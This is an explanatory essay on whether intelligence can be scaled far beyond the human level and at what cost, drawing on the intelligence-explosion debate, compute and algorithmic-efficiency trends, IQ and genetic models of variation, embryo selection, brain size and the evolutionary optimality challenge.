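# Can intelligence be scaled far above the human level, and at what cost?

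## What is the argument, and what would "cheap" and "feasible" mean?

Intelligence here means the capacity to use information to reach goals in many kinds of situation. Since at least the 1960s, researchers have argued about whether machines could have far more of it than people do. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a machine superior to itself, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, turned Good's claim into an economic question. He asked how much ability an investment in computing power or better algorithms adds, and whether the added ability is enough to make the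 next investment possible.

This debate mixes two disputes, one about whether anything could be much more intelligent than the smartest human and one about what it would cost. People who disagree about the cost often argue as if they disagreed about the possibility, and the reverse also happens.

### The sceptical argument

The case that intelligence is hard to increase usually runs through evolution:

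1. Intelligence gave human beings enormous advantages over other species.
2. Natural selection therefore kept raising it until further gains stopped paying for their costs, such as the food that a bigger brain burns and the wider birth canal that a bigger head needs.
3. The human range, meaning the span from weak to best human performers, is narrow, as one would expect of a species that has reached that stopping point.
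4. So gains far beyond the present human level should be hard to get.

The argument is about returns on cognitive investment, meaning how much extra capability or benefit comes from a given increase in brain tissue, computing power or research effort. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that these returns diminish at some point. Sceptics, who need not believe in an absolute ceiling on intelligence, hold that returns diminish close to the human level, and ask why anyone is confident that this happens only far above it.

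The phrase "stopped paying" is ambiguous, because selection rewards individuals who leave more offspring, whereas the first premise is about the success of a whole species. An ancestor with a more demanding brain bore the biological burden alone but shared its inventions with neighbours, so selection could have stopped well short of what would have served the group. The burdens in the second premise are also those of a primate body. The birth canal, for example, doesn't limit the size of a data centre. Even if evolution did take every easy gain open to it (in their "evolutionary optimality challenge", Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg ask why it would have left any), the sceptic must still show that whatever stopped brains would stop other designs.

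### The narrow range, used the other way

Writers who expect intelligence to be cheap also rely on the third premise. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that in everyday life we picture a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, because human minds are the only ones we deal with socially. He drew a longer line that starts with a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, and continues to the right. He was measuring distance in brain design. Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic difference between them amounts to "engine tweaks". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told him that it seemed wrong and that Einstein should be far off to the right.

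In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the blogger Scott Alexander restated the claim using more measures. He wrote that the gap from mouse to chimpanzee is immense and the gap from an average person to Einstein is trivial, whether one counts neurons, evolutionary work or performance on tasks.

This argument leads to a forecast. If tweaks separate an ordinary mind from one that remade physics, then tweaks can have large effects, and engineers who have built an AI at the level of the village idiot are close to building one at Einstein's. *The range of human intelligence*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress, describes the forecast that progress around the human level will seem very fast because the engineering distance is small but looks large to us. In a line quoted in the Wikipedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky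 attributes the apparent jump to anthropomorphism, our habit of treating two neighbouring points as the ends of the scale.

The premise that people differ little can support two opposite conclusions only because it is ambiguous. The sceptic's argument requires that people perform similarly because they are all near a limit, while the optimist's requires that they be similar in design but far apart in achievement. Nearly identical brains are compatible with either view, so anatomy can't settle which is right. Even if small changes in design produced large differences in ability, that wouldn't prove that improvement is easy. AI Impacts points out that breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but it doesn't follow that adding a random part would make it better.

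### Performance, effort and benefit

Much of the confusion goes away if we distinguish performance, development effort and benefit. Performance is how well a system does a task, such as its chess rating or its share of correct answers. Development effort is what it takes to build a system that performs at that level. AI Impacts explicitly separates performance from development effort. Slate Star Codex lists evolutionary work and task performance side by side, as though they had to agree, but a small gain in performance may take decades of engineering and a large one may take an afternoon. Benefit is what the performance brings to whoever has it, such as surviving children, a profit or a cure.

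People can agree on every measurement of a system and still disagree about whether returns are diminishing, because the answer depends on which quantity they use. Suppose a system's accuracy on some question rises from 50% to 75%, then to 87.5%, then to 93.75%. Each improvement halves the remaining errors, but the gain in accuracy shrinks from 25 percentage points to 12.5 to 6.25, which looks like sharply diminishing returns. Now suppose the system has to chain many steps together and a single mistake spoils the result. At 99% accuracy per step, it can take about ten steps before its chance of making no mistakes drops to 90%. At 99.9%, it can take about a hundred, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets it take about ten times as many steps with the same reliability.

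Benefit can also lag behind performance. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that cells age at their own pace, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. His argument is a good one about laboratory science but much weaker about fields that need no laboratory, such as mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. In any case, Kelly's argument is about the benefits of intelligence, and gives no reason to think that high performance is impossible or expensive to build.

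Much higher intelligence is **feasible** if some physical system could have it, whatever the cost. It is **cheap** if the cost of each further gain stays flat or falls as ability rises. Cheap implies feasible, at least over the range where the cost stays low, but the reverse does not hold.

Yudkowsky describes a world, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle", where machine intelligence is feasible but not cheap. In most search problems the number of possibilities grows exponentially, so each equal improvement in performance requires multiplying the computing power. An AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself then gets back only log(*w*). With logarithms to base ten, a million units of work return 6. Reinvesting those 6 raises the total return only to about 6.000003, so self-improvement nearly stops. Engineers in this world can build a machine equal to the mathematician John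 von Neumann, which they know is possible because he existed. But the easy discoveries have already been made, millions of such machines achieve only logarithmically more than one, and it costs less to hire people.

In that scenario, more compute yields little extra ability and more ability yields little extra discovery, though either could happen without the other. Yudkowsky does not believe in the fizzle. His case for an "intelligence explosion" starts from the human fossil record, in which *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*.

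Some sceptics doubt that intelligence far above the human level is feasible. Kelly, for example, asks what evidence we have that humans are not the limit of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near the human level is unlikely, at least for groups of AI systems working together, because engineers can copy digital systems exactly, run them faster and give them larger memories. They expect progress to end where returns diminish or computing reaches hard limits. This is a judgement based on how computers work, and nobody has measured where the plateau lies.

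### Is there a single scale at all?

Kelly has a more basic objection, which would make the question meaningless if it succeeded. He argues that intelligence is not one dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no definite meaning. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because no single measure applies to them all. Engineers also face trade-offs, and Kelly expects a mind built to do everything to be worse at each task than a specialist.

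The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, state the objection more precisely. They imagine sorting all cognitive work into types of task, giving each type a weight, measuring a system on every type and combining the results. Under "Model X", the system's intelligence might be 3.56. There will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible but uses different weights, and under which the system's score is very different.

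One reply is to compare systems task by task instead of by a single number. "Better than any human at chess" is clear, and so is the same claim about proving theorems or writing software. If one system did better than another at every task, all sensible weightings of the tasks would rank it higher. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence in roughly this way, as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks of human interest. As a yardstick, they suggest tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any system will be better across so many tasks. They expect AI to keep combining superhuman strengths with odd failures for as long as its architecture differs from ours.

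The other reply is to average over so many tasks that no particular choice of them dominates. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*, proposed such a measure in 2007. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every task μ that a computer could in principle simulate, including tasks whose rules change as the agent acts. V is the agent's expected total reward on the task. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the task. Simpler tasks weigh more, so a 10-bit task counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. An agent must do well across an enormous variety of problems to score highly, so a chess program would score very low.

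This gives "more intelligent in general" a precise meaning, which is more than Kelly allows, but it does not fully answer Model Y. The shortest program for a task depends on the programming language, and a preference for simple tasks is itself a choice of weights. Genewein and colleagues consider restricting the measure to tasks that people care about now or will care about later, but someone then has to decide which tasks those are. The score also can't be calculated in practice, because no procedure can compute K for every task. The same report lists measuring general intelligence above the human level with any finite set of tests as an unsolved problem. Finally, twice the score need not mean twice the effort or twice the usefulness, so phrases like "ten times human intelligence" have no clear meaning unless someone specifies what is being multiplied.

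Kelly's objection doesn't favour the sceptic, though, because the premises about a narrow range and a nearby limit need a scale just as much as Yudkowsky's diagram does. Without one, it makes no sense to say that a machine could be above us or that we are near the top. Kelly half concedes this when he sets aside the problem of the single dimension to ask whether humans are already at the maximum.

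### Measuring the investment

The resources required are easier to measure, at least for machines. **Compute** is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people talk in **orders of magnitude**, or factors of ten. Going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP is an increase of two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold.

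Raw compute doesn't account for better algorithms. **Algorithmic efficiency** measures how little compute a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, has since fallen by a factor of about three each year. **Effective compute** is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If algorithms have become nine times as efficient since the base year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 9 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute.

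The same report estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. It multiplies the annual growth in compute per dollar (about 1.5 times), hardware spending (about 2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (about 3 times) to get 11.25, which it rounds down to 10. Each factor is uncertain, so the product is even more uncertain, and other published estimates are higher.

People disagree about how much that growth raises ability. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too, but if each equal step in ability takes ten times the compute of the last, it grows only linearly. Kelly thought in 2017 that the record fitted linear growth. He reported that the futurist Ray Kurzweil, an optimist, had told him much the same, that each added level takes exponentially more computation and complexity.

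Even on the second description, whether scaling is expensive depends on whether cost is measured in effective compute or in dollars. Hardware improvements of 1.5 times a year and algorithmic improvements of 3 times a year together multiply the effective compute a dollar buys by 4.5 each year. For as long as both trends lasted, a laboratory with a fixed budget could afford a tenfold step about every year and a half. Each step would take ten times as much effective compute as the one before, but its price in dollars would not rise.

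## How wide is the human range, and what does the spread between people show?

IQ can't measure how wide the human range is, because it only shows how people rank against each other. A test produces a raw score, such as 31 right answers out of 40. The test's makers rank a large sample of people by raw score and then assign IQs so that the results fit a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15. The SD measures spread, and on a bell curve about two-thirds of people are within one SD of the average. An IQ of 130 therefore means that someone did better than about 98% of people, but it doesn't measure how much better. Unlike length or weight, IQ has no ratio scale, so an IQ of 140 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70.

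The width of the IQ curve is also an assumption. Among eight billion people, the top scorer must be a little more than six standard deviations above the mean, at an IQ of about 195, whether they can barely beat the runner-up or can solve problems that everyone else on Earth couldn't solve together.

Because IQ ranks people against their own generation, it can also hide large changes in what people can do. The average is 100 in every generation by definition, but *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) reports that raw scores rose over roughly a century by the equivalent of 30 IQ points in some cases. Hsu, a physicist who works on the genetics of cognition, attributes much of the rise to better living conditions and schooling. The average American adult in 1900 had about seven years of school. A gain of 30 points, the distance from the average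 to the top 2%, was possible without redesigning the brain.

### Measuring in natural units

Some abilities have units of their own, and the width of the human range then depends on which ability we pick. In the 1930s the psychologist David Wechsler compared people on such abilities and found that the best person in a thousand was often only two or three times as good as the worst, which makes the human range look narrow.

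AI Impacts collected evidence that the range of human ability is wide. William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the largest group. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Some people claim that programmers also differ tenfold in productivity, though others dispute this. AI Impacts infers that the distance from mediocre ability to genius is many times the distance from no ability to mediocre.

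It also gives reasons for doubt. The samples include only people skilled enough to be in the field, so the whole population presumably varies more. On the other hand, the gaps may come from training, motivation or a mixture of unrelated skills rather than from general ability.

The measured spread between people also depends on the task. The Putnam's organisers set problems to separate very good students from one another, and most people would score zero on them however narrow the human range was. A spelling test for ten-year-olds would make most adults look identical.

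Differences in output can also exaggerate differences in ability when a job has many parts. Suppose a piece of research takes eight steps, from choosing a question to writing up the answer, and one researcher is a third better than another at every step. If the advantages multiply, the first researcher is (4/3)^8, or about ten, times as productive. So Shockley's tenfold gap and Wechsler's small ratios could both be right.

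The benefits of extra ability don't seem to run out within the human range. Hsu describes a long study of gifted children who were all in roughly the top 1% at age 13. Those who had scored at the level of 1 in 10,000 were much more likely to earn an advanced degree, a patent or a permanent university post than those who had barely qualified for the study.

### Better designs and better copies

Grace (2015) argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that a machine which reaches the bottom of the human range may not soon reach the top, even if people with similar designs differ widely in achievement, as on Yudkowsky's scale. The smartest people may be better copies of the design that everyone shares.

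Katja Grace of AI Impacts asks us to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. You are building your own car, which is not quite as fast as the slowest one in the yard. Getting yours to two miles an hour wouldn't mean it will soon be as fast as the best of them, even though the cars in the yard are so similar. A slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, which someone could fix in an afternoon because the design work is already done, whereas getting from the first car that could do two miles an hour to a rocket car took about two centuries.

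Grace makes the same point by comparing dead and living people. Their brains are closely similar, and AI has long been more capable than dead people, but nobody took that as a sign that it was about to overtake living ones. One reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed and said this was her point, that brains can be similar in structure and still differ in the ways that matter.

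The same reader asked whether computers might also become better copies of their own design quickly. Grace thought this unlikely, because it would mean that engineers had a good design but only broken versions of it, while the best AI at any time is by definition the best anyone has managed to build. I think that answer is too hasty, or at least that we can't settle the question by analogy. Engineers can sometimes get much more from an existing design by giving it more data or computing power, and they can measure how much more.

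Scott Alexander objects on Slate Star Codex that broken parts may explain why people differ, but not why the gap between a mouse and an average person looks so much larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. He suggests that it may not be larger. He imagines an IQ scale for animals on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20 and Einstein 200. Damage to a design as good as Einstein's could leave the average person at 100 and the village idiot at 50, still far above any chimpanzee. The human range would then be wide because so much of the design can break. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a scale that could supply real ones.

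### How much damage should we expect?

Harmful mutations keep arriving, and natural selection keeps removing them. Their frequency settles where the two flows are equal, which geneticists call **mutation-selection balance**.

Each of us has two copies of nearly every gene. Let *u* be the chance that a copy picks up a harmful mutation in one generation. Let *hs* be the fraction by which one bad copy reduces its carrier's expected number of children (*s* is the cost of having two bad copies, and *h* is the share of that cost that a single one inflicts). If a fraction *q* of all copies are bad, mutation adds about *u* to that fraction each generation and selection removes about *q* × *hs*. The two cancel when

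*q* ≈ *u*/(*hs*)

Using the round numbers *u* = 0.00001 and *hs* = 0.01, *q* is 0.001, so one copy in a thousand is bad. If 10,000 genes matter to the brain, a person has 20,000 copies of them and carries about 20 bad ones on average. The SD is about √20, or 4.5, so almost everyone carries between 7 and 33.

This calculation does not include the difficulty of designing a better brain. People would differ by about this much whether improving on the design was easy or impossible, so Grace thinks the spread is very poor evidence about machines. She allows that it would be some evidence if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of the next improvement.

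The same numbers imply a limit on what repair could achieve. If bad copies were the only source of differences between people and all did equal harm, a person with none would be 20/4.5, or about 4.5 SDs, above the average. About one person in 500 million would have none by chance, so more than a dozen people alive today would already be as intelligent as the human design allows.

In *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) searched the protein-coding DNA of about 455,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, for very rare variants, including ones that cut a protein short. People who carried more of the damaging variants had less education, slower reactions and lower reasoning scores. The effect was strongest in genes where natural selection removes most damaging variants. The researchers also linked eight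 individual genes to these measures, and in all eight a broken copy went with worse results.

*Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) found the same direction of effect on *g* in 76,783 people. Psychologists can extract *g*, the general factor, from a set of cognitive tests because people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The study excluded anyone diagnosed with schizophrenia, autism or intellectual disability, so those diagnoses can't explain the result.

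The details fit the simple model less well. If 20 equally harmful variants per person explained all the variation in IQ, each would lower it by about 3.4 points. In the data from Chen and colleagues, a broken copy of the gene *KDM5B* was associated with a reasoning score about half an SD lower, equivalent to 8 points. For *RC3H2* the difference was 17 points, though that estimate rests on 16 people. The variants are also rarer than those in the model. About 1 person in 1,900 had a broken *KDM5B*, compared with 1 in 500 for each gene in the model. The formula would lead us to expect more harmful variants to be rarer, because selection removes them faster, and a search for individual genes finds the largest effects first.

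Rare harmful variants can't explain all of the differences in intelligence between people. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using the methods of 2016 and 2017, estimates that common variants can explain more than a third of the variation in test scores. Chen and colleagues note that earlier studies had found nearly 4,000 places in the genome where common variants have a small effect on cognition.

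### Adding up the good variants

A calculation based on common variants is far more optimistic. Suppose *n* genes affect intelligence, each has a better and a worse version that are equally common, and every better copy adds the same small amount. The average person then has *n* better copies out of a possible 2*n*, and the SD across people is √(*n*/2). The best possible genotype has *n* more better copies than average, which puts it *n* ÷ √(*n*/2) = √(2*n*) genetic SDs above the mean. For *n* = 10,000, that is about 141 SDs.

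Using a rougher version of this calculation, Hsu estimates a possible improvement of about 100 SDs. He supposes that John von Neumann was six SDs above average, which would take about 600 extra favourable variants out of 10,000 and leave most of the possible improvement unused. Nobody has come near the maximum because inheriting so many favourable variants at once is extremely unlikely.

The mutation model has the same number of genes but gives only 4.5 SDs of headroom. Almost all of the difference comes from how common the worse versions of the genes are. When a typical person carries 20 of them, there are few to remove. In another of Hsu's examples, a typical person carries 1,000, and the headroom is a little over 30 SDs.

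His figure of 10,000 variants is shaky. He compared the DNA of pairs of people, expecting those with different scores to differ in more places. The signal he was looking for was about 40 extra differences, but random fluctuations were about 1,500. Averaging over several thousand people reduced these fluctuations only to between 50 and 100, still more than the signal. He takes the result as a rough upper limit.

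Breeders have pushed traits far outside their natural range in other species. After more than 100 generations of selection on maize, the strains bred for high and low oil content differed by about 32 standard deviations of the original population, and the breeders were still making progress. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day, a rate probably no wild hen ever reached. But a hen takes about a day to make an egg, and adding more good genetic variants doesn't remove that kind of limit.

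Height is a better example of why 100 SDs shouldn't be taken literally, because Hsu's method gave about the same number of variants for height as for cognitive ability. An SD of adult height is about 7 cm among people of the same sex, so by the same calculation the ideal genotype for height would make someone seven metres taller than average, though their skeleton and heart would fail long before they reached that height.

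Adding up the effects of individual genes accounts well for IQ differences among existing people. The IQs of identical twins raised together have a correlation of 0.82, those of full siblings raised together 0.47 and those of unrelated adoptive siblings 0.05, roughly in proportion to the genes they share. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relation, and 0 means none.) Hsu explains that this pattern could appear even if genes interacted strongly. If 5% of the copies of each of two genes are of a rare type, the two rare types occur together only about 0.25% of the time, so their interaction contributes little to the differences between people. Additivity within the narrow range of existing genotypes is therefore a poor guide to a genotype that nobody has ever had.

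Variants also affect more than one trait. *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* (Simons and Bullaughey, 2017) models a population in which selection favours intermediate values of many traits at once, so how common a variant becomes depends on all its effects together. Six of the eight genes that Chen and colleagues found had effects beyond cognition. Broken copies of *KDM5B*, for example, were associated with differences in grip strength and bone density and with bipolar disorder. If side effects like these were random in direction, many would cancel out across thousands of variants, but if most were harmful, they would add up.

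Nobody knows how soon additivity fails. But Hsu's main conclusion would hold even if only 5% of the 141 SDs were achievable, since that is about seven SDs, more than his guess for von Neumann. There is a good case that people could be somewhat smarter than anyone so far, but hardly any case for a person at 100 SDs. We can't infer much about machines from either, because Hsu is recombining the parts of a design that already works, which is closer to repairing Grace's rocket cars than to inventing them.

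### What would it cost to collect the gain?

Parents who use IVF could in principle use a little of this headroom by choosing among their embryos. A clinic would read each embryo's DNA, add up the estimated effects of its genetic variants and implant the embryo with the highest score. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most about 9 IQ points.

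We can reconstruct that figure. If common variants explain a third of the variance in IQ, a perfect genetic score based on them would explain about a sixth among siblings, because the genetic variance among siblings is about half that in the population. A sixth of the variance corresponds to an SD of about 6 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 SDs above the mean, which here is a little over 9 points.

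Real genetic scores do worse than a perfect one because researchers have to estimate thousands of tiny effects from a limited number of people, and because some of what a score predicts in the general population reflects family circumstances, which siblings share. If a score explained only 5% of the variation among unrelated people and half of that among siblings, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain less than 4 IQ points.

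Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain from selection. Even with a perfect genetic score, choosing the best of 100 embryos would gain about 15 IQ points and the best of 1,000 about 20, so ten times as many embryos would add only about 5 points. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years.

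They thought much larger changes were possible if scientists could make eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could then select the best embryos, derive eggs and sperm from them, make new embryos and select again. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* describes this as several generations of breeding in a fraction of the time a person takes to grow up, with a theoretical gain of several standard deviations. The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Because each round starts from the embryos selected in the last, gains accumulate for as long as useful variation remains, as with the maize, whereas adding more embryos to a single round soon brings little further gain.

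### What does a bigger brain buy?

Brain volume allows a more direct estimate of how much intelligence increases with added cognitive resources, since scanners can measure it and people differ in it a good deal. Slate Star Codex cites a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That range is nearly as large as the gap between the smallest of those brains and a large chimpanzee's.

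The correlation between brain volume and IQ has shrunk as the evidence has grown. An early MRI study reported 0.51 in healthy men, and later analyses gave 0.33 and, for the best intelligence tests, about 0.40. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) pooled 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and found 0.24. Across hundreds of defensible combinations of methods and samples, their results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three-quarters were no higher than 0.26. Selective reporting seems to have inflated the published figures somewhat. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 in a single UK Biobank sample of 18,426 people, which avoids the problems of pooling.

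With a correlation of 0.24, people whose brains are one SD larger than average score 0.24 × 15 = 3.6 IQ points higher on average. With the older figure of 0.40, the difference would be 6 points. The largest and smallest values in a sample of 46 are usually about 4.4 SDs apart, so one SD of brain volume is roughly 100 cubic centimetres. Doubling a brain of 1,275 cubic centimetres would add between 12 and 13 SDs, which is about 45 IQ points at 3.6 points per SD, or 75 with the older correlation.

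That number is unreliable because it extends a line fitted to ordinary people to a brain far larger than any of theirs, and the line fails even within the normal range. Men's brains are substantially larger than women's on average, but the sexes barely differ in average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain's structure and wiring compensate for the difference in size.

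It's also unclear how much of the correlation is due to size causing intelligence. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* uses inherited variants as a natural experiment to separate cause from effect. It finds that a larger cortical surface raises intelligence, with an estimated effect of 0.13, but also that intelligence increases surface area, with an effect of 0.31. Cortical thickness has no detectable effect on intelligence. Some processes that enlarge the brain also don't improve it. *Evidence against the "normalization" prediction of the early brain overgrowth hypothesis* reports that the usual relationship between size and ability is disrupted in autistic children with enlarged brains.

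The estimate could also be too low. People with slightly larger brains have much the same wiring as everyone else, but a lineage that evolved a brain twice as large would have had time to reorganise the rest of the brain around the extra tissue.

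## Would evolution already have taken the easy gains?

Natural selection has had thousands of generations to find any single small genetic change that could make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, concluded that any simple major enhancement of human intelligence must be a net evolutionary disadvantage. The name comes from Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation temporarily makes a mouse brilliant.

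He reasoned that the human brain grew quickly and recently, so its main mechanisms haven't had time to become so dependent on each other that none can change. A simple mutation with a large benefit could therefore have spread. Since no such mutation has taken over the population, any that exist must have side effects that harm their carriers more than the extra intelligence helps them.

The law covers only gains that are both "simple" and "major", so it doesn't rule out small gains, or a large gain assembled from thousands of tiny ones, as in Hsu's calculation. What we know about single genes is consistent with the law. Chen and colleagues linked eight genes to cognition, and in all eight a broken copy went with worse results. But they were searching for damage, and would probably have missed a rare improvement.

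Yudkowsky compared his law to Murphy's law, which isn't a law of physics but which engineers ought to know by heart. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) turned the same idea into the **evolutionary optimality challenge**, a question to ask about any proposed enhancement. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) later put the question this way: if a change would be a beneficial enhancement, why have we not already evolved to be that way?

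The later version adds the word "beneficial." An enhancement here means anything that improves the function of part of the body beyond its normal healthy range or gives it a new capacity. Sweat glands that produced twice as much sweat would qualify, but it's obvious why we don't have them.

If we can't explain why evolution hasn't already made an enhancement, the enhancement probably has a drawback we haven't noticed. For example, mice engineered to have better memories also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. A good explanation removes this reason for suspicion, though the enhancement may still fail for another reason.

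### Three ways to answer the challenge

Conditions may have changed since our bodies evolved, which Bostrom and colleagues call **altered tradeoffs**. They compare adapting the body to new conditions to fitting a car with new tyres for icy roads, which is much easier than designing a car. We have resources our ancestors lacked, such as reliable food and surgery, and we face different demands. Hunter-gatherers had little use for reading or algebra, so selection never favoured those skills directly. A brain with more capacity for symbols and less for smells might suit us better.

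Alternatively, a trait may have been useful all along, but evolution was unable to produce it. This is called **evolutionary incapacity**. Living things can't produce certain materials. For example, no animal can grow a titanium skeleton, although bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals.

Evolution also can't plan, so it reaches a distant design only if the intermediate steps don't reduce fitness too much. The human appendix may be an example. Our ancestors might have been better off without one, since an infected appendix can kill, but a smaller appendix seems to become infected more easily. If so, selection can't eliminate the appendix by gradually shrinking it, though a surgeon can remove it in one operation.

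Evolution's search is also slow. Suppose a new gene variant makes up 0.01% of the copies in a population and raises fitness by 0.1%. The ratio of new copies to old starts at 1 to 9,999 and grows by a factor of 1.001 each generation. The variant makes up half the copies after ln(9,999)/0.001, or about 9,200, generations, which is 230,000 years at 25 years per generation. Bostrom and colleagues give the same figure but describe the variant as recessive. That must be a slip, because a recessive variant helps only people with two copies and would need around ten million generations.

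This slowness helps explain why Hsu's thousands of favourable variants might not yet have spread to everyone. Each has such a small effect that selection barely acts on it, and the environment may change before the variant becomes common.

The last kind of answer is **value discordance**, which means we want something other than the largest number of surviving descendants. Contraception is the obvious example. Great intelligence may be another. Yudkowsky points out that John von Neumann had only one child. Value discordance also covers traits that are good for society but bad for the individual who has them.

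### What a larger brain cost our ancestors

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy, so a gram of brain burns about twelve times as much as an average gram of the rest of the body. The brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together account for 70% of the energy we use at rest. An ancestor who couldn't find more food could fuel a larger brain only by using less energy for another organ or some activity.

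This burden is heaviest at the start of life. A newborn's brain uses about 60% of the body's energy, and the mother supplies that energy during pregnancy and breastfeeding.

Birth was dangerous, which may have limited brain size. The traditional account, called the obstetric dilemma, is that walking upright favours a narrow pelvis while a large-brained baby needs a wide one. Some anthropologists now dispute this, citing experiments in which people with wider hips walked and ran as efficiently as people with narrower ones. A rival account is that babies are born when they are because the mother's metabolism can't support a larger fetus, which would make energy the limit here too. Yudkowsky also doubts that the birth canal was a hard limit, because plenty of people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. He accepts that it would explain why nobody has a head three times the normal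 size.

A baby can avoid some of the problem by being born with a smaller head and growing more of its brain after birth, but its childhood is then longer. Growing up slowly was much riskier for our ancestors than it is for us. If one young person in fifty died each year, almost one in ten of those who would otherwise have lived to have children would die during a five-year delay.

Free-riding could also have kept intelligence below the level that was best for the group, since neighbours could copy a better fish trap without having to grow and feed a brain capable of inventing it. Kinship reduced the problem, because some of those neighbours shared the inventor's genes.

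Competition could have had the opposite effect. Bostrom and colleagues note that peacocks would probably do better as a species with smaller tails, but any single peacock with a smaller tail would be at a disadvantage. If people used their intelligence mainly to outmanoeuvre each other, brains could have grown larger than was good for the group.

### A pill, a gene and a computer

These answers give different results for a stimulant drug, a gene variant that enlarges the brain, and a computer.

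The evolutionary case for modafinil, which keeps people awake, is weak. The drug may increase energy use, which no longer matters much, but sleep does more than save energy, and nobody understands its other functions well. Bostrom and colleagues therefore advise caution. The case for amphetamine and methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), which help people concentrate, is stronger. An ancestor absorbed in one task might have missed a predator, but that risk matters little to an office worker.

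Evolutionary incapacity doesn't explain how stimulants could improve on evolution. No mammal produces modafinil, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that this explanation requires evolution to have been unable to produce the trait by any means, and brains already regulate their own alertness. Value discordance explains a little, since somebody with a deadline may willingly accept a side effect that evolution would have selected against. So a drug for concentration passes the evolutionary test in a modern office, but a drug for staying awake passes only if the lost sleep turns out to be unnecessary. Neither is an exception to Algernon's law, because neither makes anyone dramatically more intelligent.

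A gene variant for a moderately larger brain easily passes the altered-tradeoffs test. Food is plentiful in rich countries, surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too big for the birth canal, and a long childhood is fairly safe. The variant also passes the value-discordance test if we want discoveries more than descendants. But it fails the incapacity test. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, and Bostrom and colleagues take the rapid growth of the human brain as a sign that fairly simple genetic mechanisms control its size. Our ancestors would probably have evolved larger brains if the benefits had outweighed the drawbacks. This is good news for the enhancement, because several known drawbacks that could have stopped brain growth matter less today.

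A computer meets all three conditions. It runs on mains electricity and has no childhood, and its builders judge it by whether it does what they want. Bostrom and colleagues give high-performance silicon chips as an example of something evolution probably couldn't have made.

But their warning about other means also applies here. Evolution couldn't make chips, but it could make neurons, so the lack of silicon doesn't explain why no animal reasons better with the neurons it has.

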